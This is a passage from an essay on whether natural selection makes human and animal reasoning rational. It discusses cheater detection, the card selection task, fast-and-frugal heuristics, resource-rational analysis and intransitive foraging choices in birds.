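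Later evidence supports a more specialised mechanism. In 2002 Valerie Stone and colleagues described a man with brain damage, R.M., who was right about 70 per cent of the time when he checked whether people had taken safety precautions, but only 39 per cent of the time when he checked whether they had kept to a social contract. If people used one set of rules for everything they are permitted or obliged to do, damage to those rules should have affected both kinds of check. But R.M. is only one patient, and his injuries were extensive. Cosmides's group also found that people were worse at detecting violations of a permission rule when the person who broke it did so by mistake or had nothing to gain. General rules about permission don't explain that difference.

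Sperber and Girotto, in *Does the Selection Task Detect Cheater-Detection?*, doubt that the task is a good way to study a mechanism for detecting cheats. When people are told to look for cheats, they can just ask of each card whether it might belong to one, without thinking about what follows from an "if" statement. Someone who knows what under-age drinking is can check the right customers without being told the law. People may well have such a mechanism, but these experiments don't establish it, since they combine finding cheats with enforcing rules and understanding sentences.

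These explanations give little help to defenders of the argument from natural selection. If Cosmides and Tooby are right, selection gave people a useful skill that sometimes conflicts with logic, as it did for those who took the employer's side. If Sperber and his colleagues are right, people solve the easier versions because of what the story brings to mind. The students who failed the abstract version still made a mistake, and many stuck to it after seeing the card that proved them wrong.

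### Toads that swallow pellets

A possible defence is that the students were using a way of thinking that works well outside the laboratory. Stich anticipates this with an example from the zoologist John Alcock. One species of toad can learn from a single experience not to eat a noxious millipede, but if somebody rolls airgun pellets past it, it eats one after another until it is weighed down with them, because they have no unpleasant taste to put it off. If toads have beliefs, this one infers each time that the pellet is good to eat. The same inference is usually correct in the wild, where toads rarely encounter pellets.

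Stich uses the toad to argue that a reliable strategy need not be rational. He thinks it would be wrong for the toad to apply its strategy to pellets, even though the strategy generally yields true beliefs. He concedes that many people won't know what counts as rational for a toad, so he turns to human examples. One is the habit of expecting causes to resemble their effects. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross saw this habit in an Azande treatment for epilepsy made from the burnt skull of a bush monkey, an animal whose jerky movements look like a seizure. Stich supposes that the habit may have served our hunter-gatherer ancestors well but is out of place in cancer research.

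This example is weaker than the toad example because Stich gives no evidence that the habit was ever reliable. If the habit was never reliable, the example may show that an unreliable strategy survived selection, but it can't show that a reliable strategy is irrational.

The card task may provide a better example. In 1994 Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued that students choose cards in a way that is efficient for testing general claims about the world. Suppose somebody suspects that a new cheese makes everyone who eats it ill. In a town of 1,000 people, 20 have eaten the cheese and 50 are ill. If the suspicion is correct, all 20 who ate it are among the ill, so 40 per cent of the ill people have eaten it. If the cheese has nothing to do with the illness, only about 2 per cent of them have. Asking an ill person about the cheese is therefore informative. Asking one of the 950 healthy people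 usually reveals little, because even if the cheese is harmless, 98 per cent of them will not have eaten it.

The ill person corresponds to the 5 and the healthy person to the 4. A student who turns over the E and the 5 may be following a habit that is sensible when exceptions are rare and hard to find. But the question was about only four cards, and to answer it the student needs to turn over the 4 instead of the 5. Although the student, unlike the toad, knows what the question is, the habit would have the same fault as the toad's.

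Evolutionary psychologists speak of a *mismatch* when an evolved mechanism is used in surroundings that differ from those that shaped it, and they have also used the idea to explain errors about probability. Researchers asked staff and students at Harvard Medical School how likely it was that a person who tested positive for a disease had it, if the disease affects 1 person in 1,000 and the test wrongly gives a positive result for 5 per cent of healthy people. Only 18 per cent came close to the right answer, and many said 95 per cent. Of 1,000 people, about 1 will test positive because of the disease and about 50 will do so without it, so the chance is roughly 1 in 51, or 2 per cent. When Cosmides and Tooby reworded the problem to ask how many people out of a group would be ill, 38 of 50 participants got it right. They argue that our ancestors learned about risks by counting cases and never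 encountered percentages.

But counting does not always help. People asked how many seven-letter words in four pages of text would end in "ing" gave a figure about three times as high as people asked how many would have "n" as the second-to-last letter, even though every word ending in "ing" has "n" in that position. Samuels and colleagues conclude that the theory about counting is too simple as it stands. They suggest a separate name, *formulation errors*, for mistakes that people could avoid by restating the problem in a form their minds can handle.

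### Rational for what it evolved to do

The usual reply to Stich is to judge a mechanism by the job it evolved to do. Sperber distinguishes a mechanism's *proper domain*, the information it has the biological function of processing, from its *actual domain*, all the information in its environment that triggers it. The toad's proper domain is something like edible small animals, and its actual domain includes airgun pellets. On this view, the toad's strategy is rational because it works in its proper domain, even though an experimenter can trick the toad with pellets.

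Samuels and colleagues compare judging a cheat-detection mechanism by its performance at arithmetic to complaining that a toaster can't type. That seems right for problems to which a mechanism gives no answer. But the toad's mechanism gives a wrong answer about the pellets. That error counts against it even if it evolved to detect other things, just as a toaster that switched on whenever somebody put a letter in it would be dangerous even if it was made only for bread.

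The reply rescues the step from reliable to rational if we judge both in the same surroundings. The toad's strategy is then reliable and rational in the meadow and neither in the laboratory, so Stich has not found a strategy that is reliable but irrational. But this makes the argument's conclusion much weaker. If selection ensured only that people reason well about the problems their ancestors faced, they may reason badly about medical tests, and psychologists who report that they do may have read their data correctly. Papineau, in *The Evolution of Knowledge*, points out that evolutionary psychologists would not need to bring in the ancestral environment if human thinking worked equally well in the modern one.

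A mechanism may be unreliable even in its proper domain. If Stich's guess about rats is correct, their way of blaming food for illness evolved to deal with poison and still does, but it is wrong most of the time.

Samuels and colleagues believe that there is no principled way to choose between the two domains, and that calling a mechanism good or bad makes no clear sense until one specifies the domain. In practice, the purpose of the question often determines which domain to use. A biologist who wants to explain why toads snap at small moving things should look at meadows, while a patient who wants to know whether to trust her doctor's first impression of a test result should look at hospitals. The dispute over the experiments is about how well people reason now, so the relevant domain includes modern problems.

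Stich also asks whether a strategy is rational even in its original surroundings just because it works there. He takes the philosopher Alvin Goldman to say that it is, but is less sure himself. The almanac example gives a reason to share his doubt. A man who trusts an accurate almanac because of the colour of its cover will get true beliefs from it for as long as he keeps it, though the colour is a poor reason to trust it.

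### Why useful reasoning might not have evolved

Even if sound logic would have helped our ancestors, it does not follow that we have it, as Feldman pointed out. Stevens (2008) writes that natural selection "optimizes under constraints" and leads organisms to the best available design only if they have enough genetic variation, enough time and a constant environment. A useful mutation may never occur, or may disappear by chance while still rare.

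Inheritance can also stop a useful trait from spreading to everyone. In regions with malaria, people with one copy of the sickle-cell gene are better protected than people with none, but people with two copies have a serious blood disease. When two people with one copy each have children, on average a quarter inherit no copy, half inherit one and a quarter inherit two. Selection therefore can't produce a population where everyone has exactly one copy, although that would be best for each person. If careful reasoning depended on having exactly one copy of some gene, many children of careful reasoners would not reason carefully. A helpful gene may also lie so close to a harmful one on the same chromosome that children nearly always inherit both, and selection may then remove the two together.

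Evolution can also produce useful traits that selection did not favour for their present use. In *Sex and Death*, Sterelny and Griffiths (1999) call a trait *adaptive* if it raises fitness, and an *adaptation* if it exists because selection favoured it. The human appendix is an adaptation that is no longer adaptive, since people don't need to digest cellulose. Reading, by contrast, is very useful, but people haven't been doing it long enough for selection to have built a brain for it, so they must be using abilities that evolved for something else.

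Formal logic is more recent than reading, since Aristotle worked out the first system only about a hundred generations ago. People's ability to learn it may be a by-product of other abilities, so its usefulness does not show that selection favoured it. The same caution applies to errors. The students' preference for the 5 may be a habit that selection favoured because it helped people test other claims, or it may be an accident of how people understand sentences.

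### Where careful reasoning may have come from

The experiments lead Papineau to ask how people sent a man to the moon if they are so dumb. He accepts that most people have unreliable habits of reasoning, but thinks they can overcome them by deliberately choosing better methods. For example, someone who keeps misjudging probabilities can learn to calculate them, and other people can then learn the calculation from her without understanding why it works. Papineau thinks this practice explains written records, courts of law, double-entry bookkeeping and much else in civilisation.

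He argues that to begin doing this, people needed the idea of a true belief and the ability to work out how to get one. He thinks both came from abilities that evolved for other reasons, so people didn't need a new faculty of reason.

Papineau suggests that the idea of truth came from understanding other minds. In a standard test, a child hears that Sally puts her sweets in a basket and leaves the room, and that her mother then moves them to a drawer. When asked where Sally will look, children older than about four say the basket. They understand that Sally has a false belief and will act on it. On his account, once our ancestors could recognise false beliefs in others, they could also want to avoid having false beliefs themselves.

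The other ability is *means-end reasoning*, by which Papineau means combining separate pieces of general knowledge to choose an action. An animal might shake trees to get fruit when it is hungry and throw things at bears when it has something to throw. If a bear arrives when the animal has nothing to throw, it can save itself by shaking a tree and throwing the fruit. But it will think of this only if it can combine what it knows about trees with what it knows about bears, and it can't do that if each piece of knowledge is built into a separate habit.

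Papineau is unsure whether any other animal reasons in this way. In experiments by Anthony Dickinson and colleagues, hungry rats learned that a bar gave them dry food and a lever gave them sugar water. When the rats were later thirsty, they pressed the lever, but only if they had once drunk the sugar water while thirsty. They may have reasoned that the lever gives sugar water and that sugar water relieves thirst. But Papineau thinks they may simply have come to want sugar water for its own sake.

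He does not think means-end reasoning is entirely a by-product, because it has to be able to change what a creature does. An idea that spread through culture could not have given the brain this power unless thinking was already connected to action. He therefore believes selection must have produced at least that connection, but he leaves open whether the rest came from language, reasoning about space or something else.

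The older habits persist even when people reason deliberately. A student who has learned to look for exceptions will turn over the 4, but may still feel that the card has nothing to do with vowels, just as the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to someone who knows they are the same length. Papineau expects people to rely on the older habit when they have to act quickly.

Papineau himself notices a gap in the account, which is that people can have the idea of truth without wanting the truth. Our ancestors would have been more successful with true beliefs, but they may not have realised this. He suggests that selection could have made them want truth for its own sake, just as it made them want food and warmth without knowing how these affect reproduction. If a few people had already discovered the benefits of careful inquiry, selection could have favoured anyone who quickly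 learned it from them. As evidence, he mentions that many people are curious about matters of no practical use, such as the origin of the universe, though he admits that this curiosity may come from culture instead.

Most of Papineau's account is speculation about events that left few traces, but it is consistent with the experiments, since it explains how people can fail the card task and still invent logic. It gives little support to the argument from natural selection. On his account, people reason rationally when they have the time, training and desire to get the answer right, and nothing in their evolution ensures they will have all three.

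In 1981, well before he and Fitelson replied to Plantinga, Elliott Sober considered a similar puzzle about how natural selection could have produced the mental operations that scientists use, if our ancestors neither used scientific methods nor had any use for them. He aimed to show that evolutionary theory could deal with this without any new principle. He offered a general framework rather than a history, and invited anyone who saw a special difficulty to say what it was.

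Part of the difficulty is removed if scientists reason the same way as everybody else. A hunter who finds a broken twig, fresh dung and a single deep footprint may conclude that a lame antelope passed by that morning, because this would explain all three. An astronomer who infers an unseen planet from the irregular path of a visible one is reasoning in much the same way. Selection could have favoured this kind of inference because it helped people find antelopes, and astronomers could then have used it to find planets. A brain might need less machinery for a general rule than for one that works only on animals.

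This explanation fits poorly with the view that the mind consists mainly of specialised mechanisms like the one Cosmides and Tooby propose. If the hunter's skill applied only to animals, people could not have extended it to planets without a further ability to notice that the two problems are alike. This ability seems limited, since people who can easily find an under-age drinker in the card task usually don't notice that the problem about vowels has the same form.

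## Rules of thumb that ignore most of the evidence

Careful reasoning takes time that an animal can't always spare. In his 1990 book *The Fragmentation of Reason*, Stich argued that accuracy can require so much time, energy and brain tissue that a less reliable way of forming beliefs is fitter. The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of an adult's weight but uses roughly a fifth of the body's energy at rest.

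Delay alone can cancel the benefit of accuracy. Suppose a bird feeding on a bush full of berries can judge whether a berry is ripe in 2 seconds and be right 80 per cent of the time, or take 4 seconds and be right 95 per cent of the time. Each correct judgement gains it 1 unit and each mistake loses it 1 unit. If it takes 2 seconds, it makes 30 judgements a minute, of which on average 24 are right and 6 wrong, and gains 18 units. If it takes 4 seconds, it makes only 15 judgements and gains 13.5 units on average, even though it makes one-eighth as many mistakes.

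The careful bird would do better if a mistake lost it more than about 1.9 units, as it might if unripe berries were poisonous. It would also do better if berries were so rare that it spent a minute looking for each one, because 2 extra seconds would then hardly matter.

The philosophers Roche and Sober make the related point that organisms which take risks in forming beliefs can be fitter than those which take none. An animal that waited until it was certain would seldom be wrong but would often act too late.

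Nervous tissue takes a lot of energy to run, but it doesn't follow that better reasoning would take more. In some tasks, a very simple rule is as accurate as a complicated one.

### Take the best

Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, described a rule of this kind, which they called "take the best". Their example was the question of which of two German cities has more inhabitants, for somebody who has to answer from memory. She may know some facts about the cities that tend to go with size. Gigerenzer and Goldstein call these facts cues, and they measure a cue's *validity* by looking at all the pairs in which one city has the feature and the other doesn't. The validity is the proportion of those pairs in which the city with the feature is larger. They used nine cues:

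| Cue | Validity | Share of pairs in which only one city has it |
|---|---|---|
| National capital | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Once an exposition site | 0.91 | 0.25 |
| Football team in the top league | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| On the Intercity train line | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| State capital | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| One-letter code on licence plates | 0.75 | 0.34 |
| University | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| In the industrial belt | 0.56 | 0.30 |
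| Formerly in East Germany | 0.51 | 0.27 |

The rule works as follows:

1. If you have heard of only one of the cities, choose that one. If you have heard of neither, guess.
2. If you have heard of both, recall what you know about the most valid cue.
3. If you know that one city has the feature, and the other lacks it or you aren't sure, choose the city that has it and stop.
4. Otherwise go on to the next most valid cue. If you run out of cues, guess.

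Suppose a woman who has heard of both Hamburg and Cologne has to say which is larger. She knows that neither is the national capital, and she believes that both have held expositions, have top football teams and are on the Intercity line. These first four cues don't help her. She then remembers that Hamburg is a state capital and Cologne isn't, so she correctly chooses Hamburg. She doesn't consider licence plates, which would have favoured Cologne, since its code is K and Hamburg's is HH. If she had counted the features of each city, the state capital and licence plate cues would have cancelled out.

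The rule goes against the usual advice to take all the evidence into account. Someone who follows it ignores relevant facts that she knows, and once she stops at a cue, no number of weaker cues could change her answer.

### The contest with multiple regression

Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared take the best with several methods that use every cue. The most sophisticated was multiple regression, which weights the cues so that the predicted populations are as close as possible to the real ones, allowing for overlap between cues.

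Gigerenzer and Goldstein simulated people who had heard of different numbers of Germany's 83 largest cities and knew different amounts about them. Each simulated person answered all 3,403 possible questions about which of two cities was larger. To make the simulation realistic, the researchers first asked 26 students in Chicago which of the cities they had heard of. The familiar cities were larger than the unfamiliar ones in about 80 per cent of comparisons, so the researchers used the same rate for the simulated people.

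The take-the-best rule was right 65.8 per cent of the time on average, and regression 65.7 per cent. But take-the-best used only 5.9 pieces of information per question on average, while the other methods used all 20 (nine cues for each of the two cities, plus whether the person had heard of each). Even a version that checked the cues in random order was right 64.7 per cent of the time.

Much of this success came from the first step. Someone who has heard of half the cities and knows nothing else about them can use that step on about half the questions, and has to guess on the rest. She will be right about

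0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 65 per cent

of the time. If she then learned the names of all the other cities, her score would fall to 50 per cent, because she could no longer use her ignorance as a clue. Two of the competing methods did clearly worse than take the best, at about 62 per cent, because they often chose a city the person had never heard of over a familiar one with many cues against it. When Gigerenzer and Goldstein made these methods choose the familiar city as well, the difference disappeared.

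A more serious limitation of the contest was that regression's weights came from the same cities that appeared in the questions, so the results don't show how well either method would predict new cases. Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested this in 1999 with 20 real data sets, on subjects ranging from school drop-out rates to the fertility of fish. They split each set in half, used one half to work out the cue order or the weights, and tested the methods on both halves.

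On the half of the data used to fit them, regression was right 77 per cent of the time and take the best 75 per cent. On the other half, regression fell to 68 per cent and take the best to 71 per cent. Take the best used 2.4 cues on average, and regression used 7.7.

### Why ignoring facts can improve predictions

The reason is that a small sample contains coincidences. Suppose someone has population figures for only ten cities, and the few university cities among them happen to be small. Regression may then link universities with small cities and give wrong estimates for cities elsewhere. Statisticians call this overfitting. Take the best can also be misled by coincidences, but it has less to estimate, because it only ranks the cues and ignores how they overlap.

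A standard result in statistics makes this more precise. If one leaves out unavoidable noise, a method's average squared error is

bias² + variance.

A method's bias is how far its average prediction over many different samples would be from the truth. Its variance measures how much its predictions would change from one sample to the next.

Suppose that a simple rule has a bias of 3 and a variance of 4, and that a flexible method has no bias but a variance of 25. The simple rule's average squared error is 3² + 4 = 13, which is lower than the flexible method's 25. With four times as much data, both variances might fall to a quarter. The simple rule's error would then be 3² + 1 = 10, and the flexible method's would be 6.25. Simple rules therefore have their greatest advantage when experience is limited, as it often was for our ancestors.

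Gigerenzer and Goldstein mention a case where ignoring most of the evidence could save lives. The statistician Leo Breiman and his colleagues devised a method that sorts heart-attack patients into high-risk and low-risk groups with at most three yes-or-no questions. It was more accurate than standard statistical methods that used up to 19 variables.

### Rules that suit their surroundings

Gigerenzer concludes that psychologists have been using the wrong standard. His own standard, *ecological rationality*, counts a rule as rational if it suits the structure of the environment in which people use it, even if it violates the classical norms of inference, so by this standard the woman who stops her search at state capitals has not reasoned badly.

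This would repair the argument's step from reliable to rational, as would judging the toad only by how it does in the meadow. But the take-the-best rule does not work well everywhere. If five witnesses each have an independent 70 per cent chance of being right, a judge who listens to only one of them will be right 70 per cent of the time, while a judge who goes with the majority will be right about 84 per cent of the time. But if the other four are only repeating what the first one told them, listening to them adds nothing.

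Probability theory explains both results. In *The roots of rationality*, Bhui, Dorst and colleagues describe simple rules as approximations to Bayesian inference by someone with extreme expectations about the world. Take the best works well if one cue is likely to matter much more than the rest, and counting cues works well if they are all about equally informative. So the success of take the best doesn't discredit the classical norms, because we can use those norms to work out when it is safe to ignore evidence.

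It does show that someone can get good results without following those norms deliberately. The woman has a reason for choosing Hamburg, since state capitals tend to be large. But she may not know why she should stop there, and she might stop just as early when the remaining evidence was important. Gigerenzer and Goldstein report experiments in which people chose the city they recognised in about 90 to 100 per cent of cases, even after learning facts that counted against it. A habit this strong will sometimes lead people to ignore evidence they should use.

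The simulations also don't show that natural selection fitted our rules to our surroundings. Gigerenzer and Goldstein claim only that such rules could have evolved, and they assume for the contest that people use the take-the-best rule. Even if selection supplied the rule, it can't have supplied the knowledge that having a football team is a better guide to a city's size than having a university. People have to learn this, and they may learn it wrongly. They may also use a rule where it doesn't fit, which is the problem of mismatch again. The idea of ecological rationality is therefore useful for asking whether a particular rule suits its environment, but it doesn't guarantee that the rule will.

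### Making the best use of a limited mind

Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths propose a different standard in *Resource-rational analysis* (2020). They hold that a mind is rational if it makes the best use of its limited capacity for computation. Of all the strategies that a particular brain could carry out, the rational one is the one that maximises

expected value of the resulting action − expected cost of the thinking.

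Unlike Gigerenzer, they keep the idea that rational people maximise something, but they include the time and effort of thinking in the calculation. The bird that judges berries in 2 seconds meets this standard if its only alternative is to take 4 seconds.

Some allowance for people's limits is clearly reasonable, because a perfectly rational being would believe everything that follows logically from its other beliefs, and nobody can do that. Stich illustrates this with Oscar, a safety engineer who fails to prevent an explosion. Oscar's data logically implied an equation that any competent engineer would have recognised as a warning, but deriving it required a theorem that nobody proved until six months after the accident, so he has an excellent excuse. His colleague Otto has no such excuse for failing to order an evacuation. Otto has memorised the instruction to evacuate the building when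 a red light flashes, and he sees the light flash, but he says that ordering an evacuation just didn't occur to him.

Many people in the psychologists' experiments resemble Otto more than Oscar. In one experiment that Samuels and colleagues describe, Kahneman and Tversky told people about Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who had studied philosophy and cared about discrimination. Eighty-nine per cent of those with no training in statistics, and 85 per cent of graduate students who had studied decision science, thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman and Tversky explain such errors by proposing that people judge probability by resemblance, and Linda sounds more like a feminist than like a bank teller.

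Judging by resemblance is quick and may often give good answers. But it takes only a moment to notice that all feminist bank tellers are bank tellers, so limited computation doesn't obviously excuse the mistake about Linda. Lieder and Griffiths could reply that checking every judgement for such mistakes would take more effort than it saves. If so, the general habit is justified, but the answer about Linda is still wrong.

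The same is true of the students who turned over the wrong cards, even if the problem was not worth more effort to them. A defender of the argument from natural selection who adopts Lieder and Griffiths's standard must therefore give up the claim that people usually reason as logic and probability theory require, and can claim only that people reason as well as their brains allow.

Even this doesn't follow from evolution. Lieder and Griffiths measure an action's value by the person's own goals, but selection favours whatever raises fitness, which may not serve those goals. A better strategy may also never have arisen by mutation.

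### Whether any error would count against the theory

One could excuse almost any mistake by saying that avoiding it would have taken too much effort. The theory is testable only if it predicts how mistakes will change when thinking takes more or less effort.

Lieder and Griffiths have done this for *anchoring*, people's tendency to keep their estimates too close to their first guess. An American asked when George Washington became president may start from 1776, the year of the Declaration of Independence, and move later, but stop before the right answer, 1789.

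Suppose that someone's first guess is 16 years off and that each adjustment halves the remaining error. Each year of error loses her 1 unit, and each adjustment takes time worth 3 units. Her first adjustment reduces the error by 8 years and her second by 4, so both are worthwhile. A third would reduce it by only 2, so she should stop, although she is still 4 years off in the direction of her first guess. If each adjustment took time worth only 1.5 units, she should make the third and end up 2 years off. She should also make it if each adjustment still took 3 units of time but each year of error lost her 2 units.

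The theory therefore predicts that people will adjust less when the penalty for taking time is higher, and more when the penalty for errors is higher. Lieder, Griffiths, Quentin Huys and Noah Goodman tested this in 2018 with an estimation task in which they varied the two penalties independently. They also controlled what people knew, and let them spend as long as they liked on each estimate. Both experiments confirmed the prediction, whether people came up with the first guess themselves or the experimenters provided it. The result for provided guesses is more impressive, because earlier researchers had found that rewards for accuracy did little to reduce anchoring in that case.

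The experiments are good evidence that the size of the bias depends on incentives. They are weaker evidence that people strike the *best* balance between speed and accuracy, because the bias of someone who disliked effort and responded only roughly to rewards would change in the same direction. To show that people are close to the best balance, researchers have to know how much of a burden each adjustment is, including the unpaid mental effort.

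The theory is much harder to apply when nobody has measured the costs. Stich describes an experiment by Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and their colleagues in which people tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. Regardless of their answers, the experimenters told some people that they were doing very well and others that they were doing badly. The experimenters then admitted that the feedback was false and showed each person the instruction sheet that had assigned him to his group. People who had been told they were doing well still rated their ability more highly than those who had been told they were doing badly.

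The philosopher Gilbert Harman suggested in 1986 that people hold on to discredited beliefs because they don't keep track of their reasons for them, since doing so would clutter their memories. This sensibly explains why someone might still believe a newspaper story years after forgetting that the paper withdrew it. It fits the experiment less well, since the participants had only just learned that the feedback was false. Perhaps they had already thought of other reasons why they might be good at the task, and finding and correcting all the effects of the feedback would take too much effort, but this reply adds a limit on effort to explain a result that the limit on memory didn't. A fair test would be to pay people for accurate ratings after telling them the truth, which should weaken the false belief if effort is the obstacle.

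Critics have raised this problem for the theory as a whole. In a commentary on Lieder and Griffiths's 2020 article, Wei Ji Ma and Michael Woodford pointed out that resource-rational models are more varied than the article suggests. If researchers can choose among many possible limits after seeing the results, they will usually find one that makes the behaviour look optimal. Bhui and colleagues also mention the worry that, without clear constraints, everything could count as optimal in some form. Individual models can still fail. The model of anchoring would have failed if people had adjusted more when delays were penalised more heavily. But the general claim that minds make the best use of their resources is closer to a research strategy than to a hypothesis that one experiment could refute.

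Bhui and colleagues also describe a difficulty that no experiment could remove. Deciding how long to think about a problem itself takes thought, and so does deciding how long to spend on that decision. A mind that tried to settle every such question would never start on the original problem. It must therefore follow some fixed habits without first working out whether they are worthwhile, so it can only approximate the best use of its limited resources. Bhui and colleagues suggest that slower processes, including evolution, may have shaped these habits well. That is possible, but a defender of the argument from natural selection can't assume it, because the argument is supposed to establish that evolution shapes habits of thought well.

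## Foraging animals whose choices run in a circle

Lieder and Griffiths's standard assumes that a person has goals, which make some outcomes better for her than others. Economists usually infer such goals from choices, and they expect the choices to be *transitive*, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. If natural selection produced rational choice as well as rational inference, an animal's choices between foods should also be transitive.

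Economists want transitivity partly because their mathematics depends on it. Schmidt and Stolpe (2011) explain in *Transitivity in health utility measurement* that a well-defined utility function requires it. Such a function gives each option a number, and the person always prefers the option with the higher number. If A's number is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, C's can't be higher than A's.

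People with circular preferences may also be easy to exploit. Suppose a woman prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny to exchange any fruit for one she prefers. If she starts with a banana, she will exchange it for an apple, then the apple for a cherry, and then the cherry for a banana, which leaves her with the fruit she started with and three pence less.

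### A bird with two days to survive

An animal whose choices run in a circle may be doing the best it can. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*, modelled a forager that has to survive the winter on limited energy reserves. The model has three options that differ in risk and yield, only two of which are available to the animal. They used dynamic programming, working backwards from the end of the winter to find the best choice at each level of reserves.

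They found that the best choices can violate transitivity, because an option the animal doesn't take now may protect it from "a run of bad luck in the future". A smaller example, with invented figures, shows how this can happen. A well-fed bird has to survive two more days. It can go one day without food, but it will then be hungry, and a hungry bird starves unless it finds food that day. It can feed in two of these three places, and the same two are available on both days:

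| Place | Chance of escaping predators for a day | Chance of finding food |
|---|---|---|
| A, a field | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| B, a thicket | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| C, a garden | 0.9 | 1.0 |

On the second day, a well-fed bird should go wherever it is safest from predators. A hungry bird must both escape predators and find food, and its chance of doing so is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 in the field, 0.2 in the thicket and 0.9 in the garden. Its best choice on the first day depends on which two places it has:

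- **Field or thicket.** If it starts in the field, its chance of surviving both days is 0.8 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.56. If it starts in the thicket, the chance is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52. It should choose the field.
- **Thicket or garden.** Starting in the thicket gives 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92. Starting in the garden gives 0.9 × 1 = 0.90. It should choose the thicket.
- **Garden or field.** The garden is the better place on the second day, whether or not the bird is hungry. Starting there gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and starting in the field gives 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. It should choose the garden.

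The bird should therefore choose the garden over the field, the field over the thicket, and the thicket over the garden. The garden is better than the field because it is safer and more reliable. But it is such a good place for a hungry bird that, if it will be available tomorrow, the bird can risk spending today in the thicket, where it will probably find nothing. The field is too dangerous and unreliable for the bird to rely on in the same way.

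A bird that ranked the three places in a fixed order would make the wrong choice in at least one pair. The least harmful order is garden, field, thicket, which is wrong only when the choice is between the thicket and the garden. In that case, the bird would survive 90 times in 100 instead of 92. Selection would favour the circular choices over this order, unless a brain that could adjust to the available places lowered the bird's fitness more than the better choices raised it.

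The bird's preferences are not circular if all three places will be open on the second day. Its chance of survival is then 0.92 if it starts in the thicket, 0.90 in the garden and 0.76 in the field, so it should rank them in that order whichever two are open on the first day. This also makes the bird harder to exploit than the woman with the fruit. If somebody kept offering it exchanges, it would have reason to expect all three places to remain available, and its preferences would stop being circular.

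### Options that come and go

The bird's circular choices depend on the danger of going hungry. In *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014) showed that even an animal that gathers food as fast as possible can violate transitivity. According to the University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*, their result assumes that the options available now help predict what will be available soon, and that at least one option takes a different amount of time to handle from the others. Handling time matters because an animal that is busy with a slow item can miss a better one.

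McNamara and his colleagues also found that an option the animal does not choose can affect its choice between two others. This violates another principle of rational choice, the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, under which adding a poorer option should not change someone's preference between the original two.

The university's account compares the animal to a property developer who buys, renovates and sells one house at a time. Suppose she has a year to work in. In this example, with invented figures, house A takes 4 months and earns her £30,000, house B takes 12 months and earns £80,000, and house C takes 8 months and earns £55,000. She should buy B if the only other house for sale is A, or if it is C. But if all three are for sale, and A will sell quickly while C will still be available in four months, she should buy A now and C afterwards, and earn £85,000. The availability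 of C reverses her choice between A and B, even though C by itself is a worse purchase than B.

*Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* points out that in McNamara and his colleagues' model, an extra option has this effect only if choices may be unavailable in future. This is common in nature, since fruit rots and prey runs away. But the models show only that selection could favour such choices, and an animal might violate transitivity for other reasons.

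### Jays and raisins

In the autumn of 1997 the biologist Thomas Waite tested 12 semi-tame grey jays in Algonquin Park, Ontario. Jays store food for the winter, and each bird could hop into one of two wire-mesh tubes, take the raisins and fly off to hide them. Going further into a tube presumably seemed more dangerous. Waite offered one raisin 28 cm inside (A), two raisins 42 cm inside (B) and three raisins 56 cm inside (C), and gave each bird 50 choices between each pair of options.

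On average, the jays chose A over B 71 per cent of the time, and B over C 82 per cent of the time. Consistent preferences would have led them to choose A over C at least as often, but they did so only 48 per cent of the time. Five of the 12 birds completed the circle by choosing C more often than A. For three of the five, the difference was statistically significant, but not after Waite corrected for the number of tests. The jays therefore clearly violated the stricter forms of transitivity, but it is unclear whether their preferences ran in a circle.

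A simple rule of thumb could explain the result. If a jay takes the nearer food unless the other tube holds much more, it won't go further in for one extra raisin, but it might for two. Waite also considered whether the behaviour could be adaptive, using a modified version of a model of Houston's. In the model, birds make more mistakes when the mistakes matter less, and the value of an option depends on how fast the bird will gather food later, which depends in turn on which pair of options it faces. With figures Waite chose to resemble the experiment, the model predicted that jays would take A over B 61 per cent of the time, B over C 64 per cent, and A over C 50 per cent. He did not claim that the real jays were choosing in the best way, and since he was free to choose the figures, the similarity shows only that they might have been doing so.

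*Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* found circular food choices in a monkey that had eaten its fill, and found that hunger made choices more consistent. This fits the idea that animals make more mistakes when little depends on the choice.

### Hummingbirds and a third flower

People sometimes change their minds between two products when a shop adds a third that is clearly worse than one of them. The worse product acts as a decoy and makes the one it resembles look better. Bateson, Healy and Hurly (2002), in *Irrational choices in hummingbird foraging behaviour*, looked for the same effect in 16 wild rufous hummingbirds in the Rocky Mountains. They used a plastic plate with 18 wells of sugar water, and coloured rings showed which kind of "flower" each well was:

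| Flower | Volume (microlitres) | Sugar | Energy gained (joules per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 15 | 40% | 81.9 |
| Competitor | 45 | 30% | 92.0 |
| Decoy | 10 | 35% | 59.5 |

The decoy had less nectar than the target, and its nectar was weaker than the target's but stronger than the competitor's, so Bateson and her colleagues expected it to make the target more popular. Each bird made at least 150 choices between the target and the competitor with the decoy present, and at least 150 without it. The researchers analysed the last 100 choices in each treatment.

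The decoy had the opposite effect, raising the competitor's share of choices between the original two flowers from 59 per cent to about 68 per cent. Seven birds also violated *regularity*, the principle that adding an option should never increase an existing option's share of choices. Six of them chose the competitor more often when the decoy was present, even though some of their visits now went to the decoy.

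Bateson and colleagues suggest that the birds may have attended mainly to volume. The decoy's volume was close to the target's, so the decoy may have taken visits mostly from the target, though this would not explain why some birds visited the competitor more often than before. The researchers call the behaviour irrational only in a limited sense. The birds preferred the competitor to the target in both treatments, as birds trying to gain energy quickly should, and the change in preference was small.

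### When hunger explains the decoy

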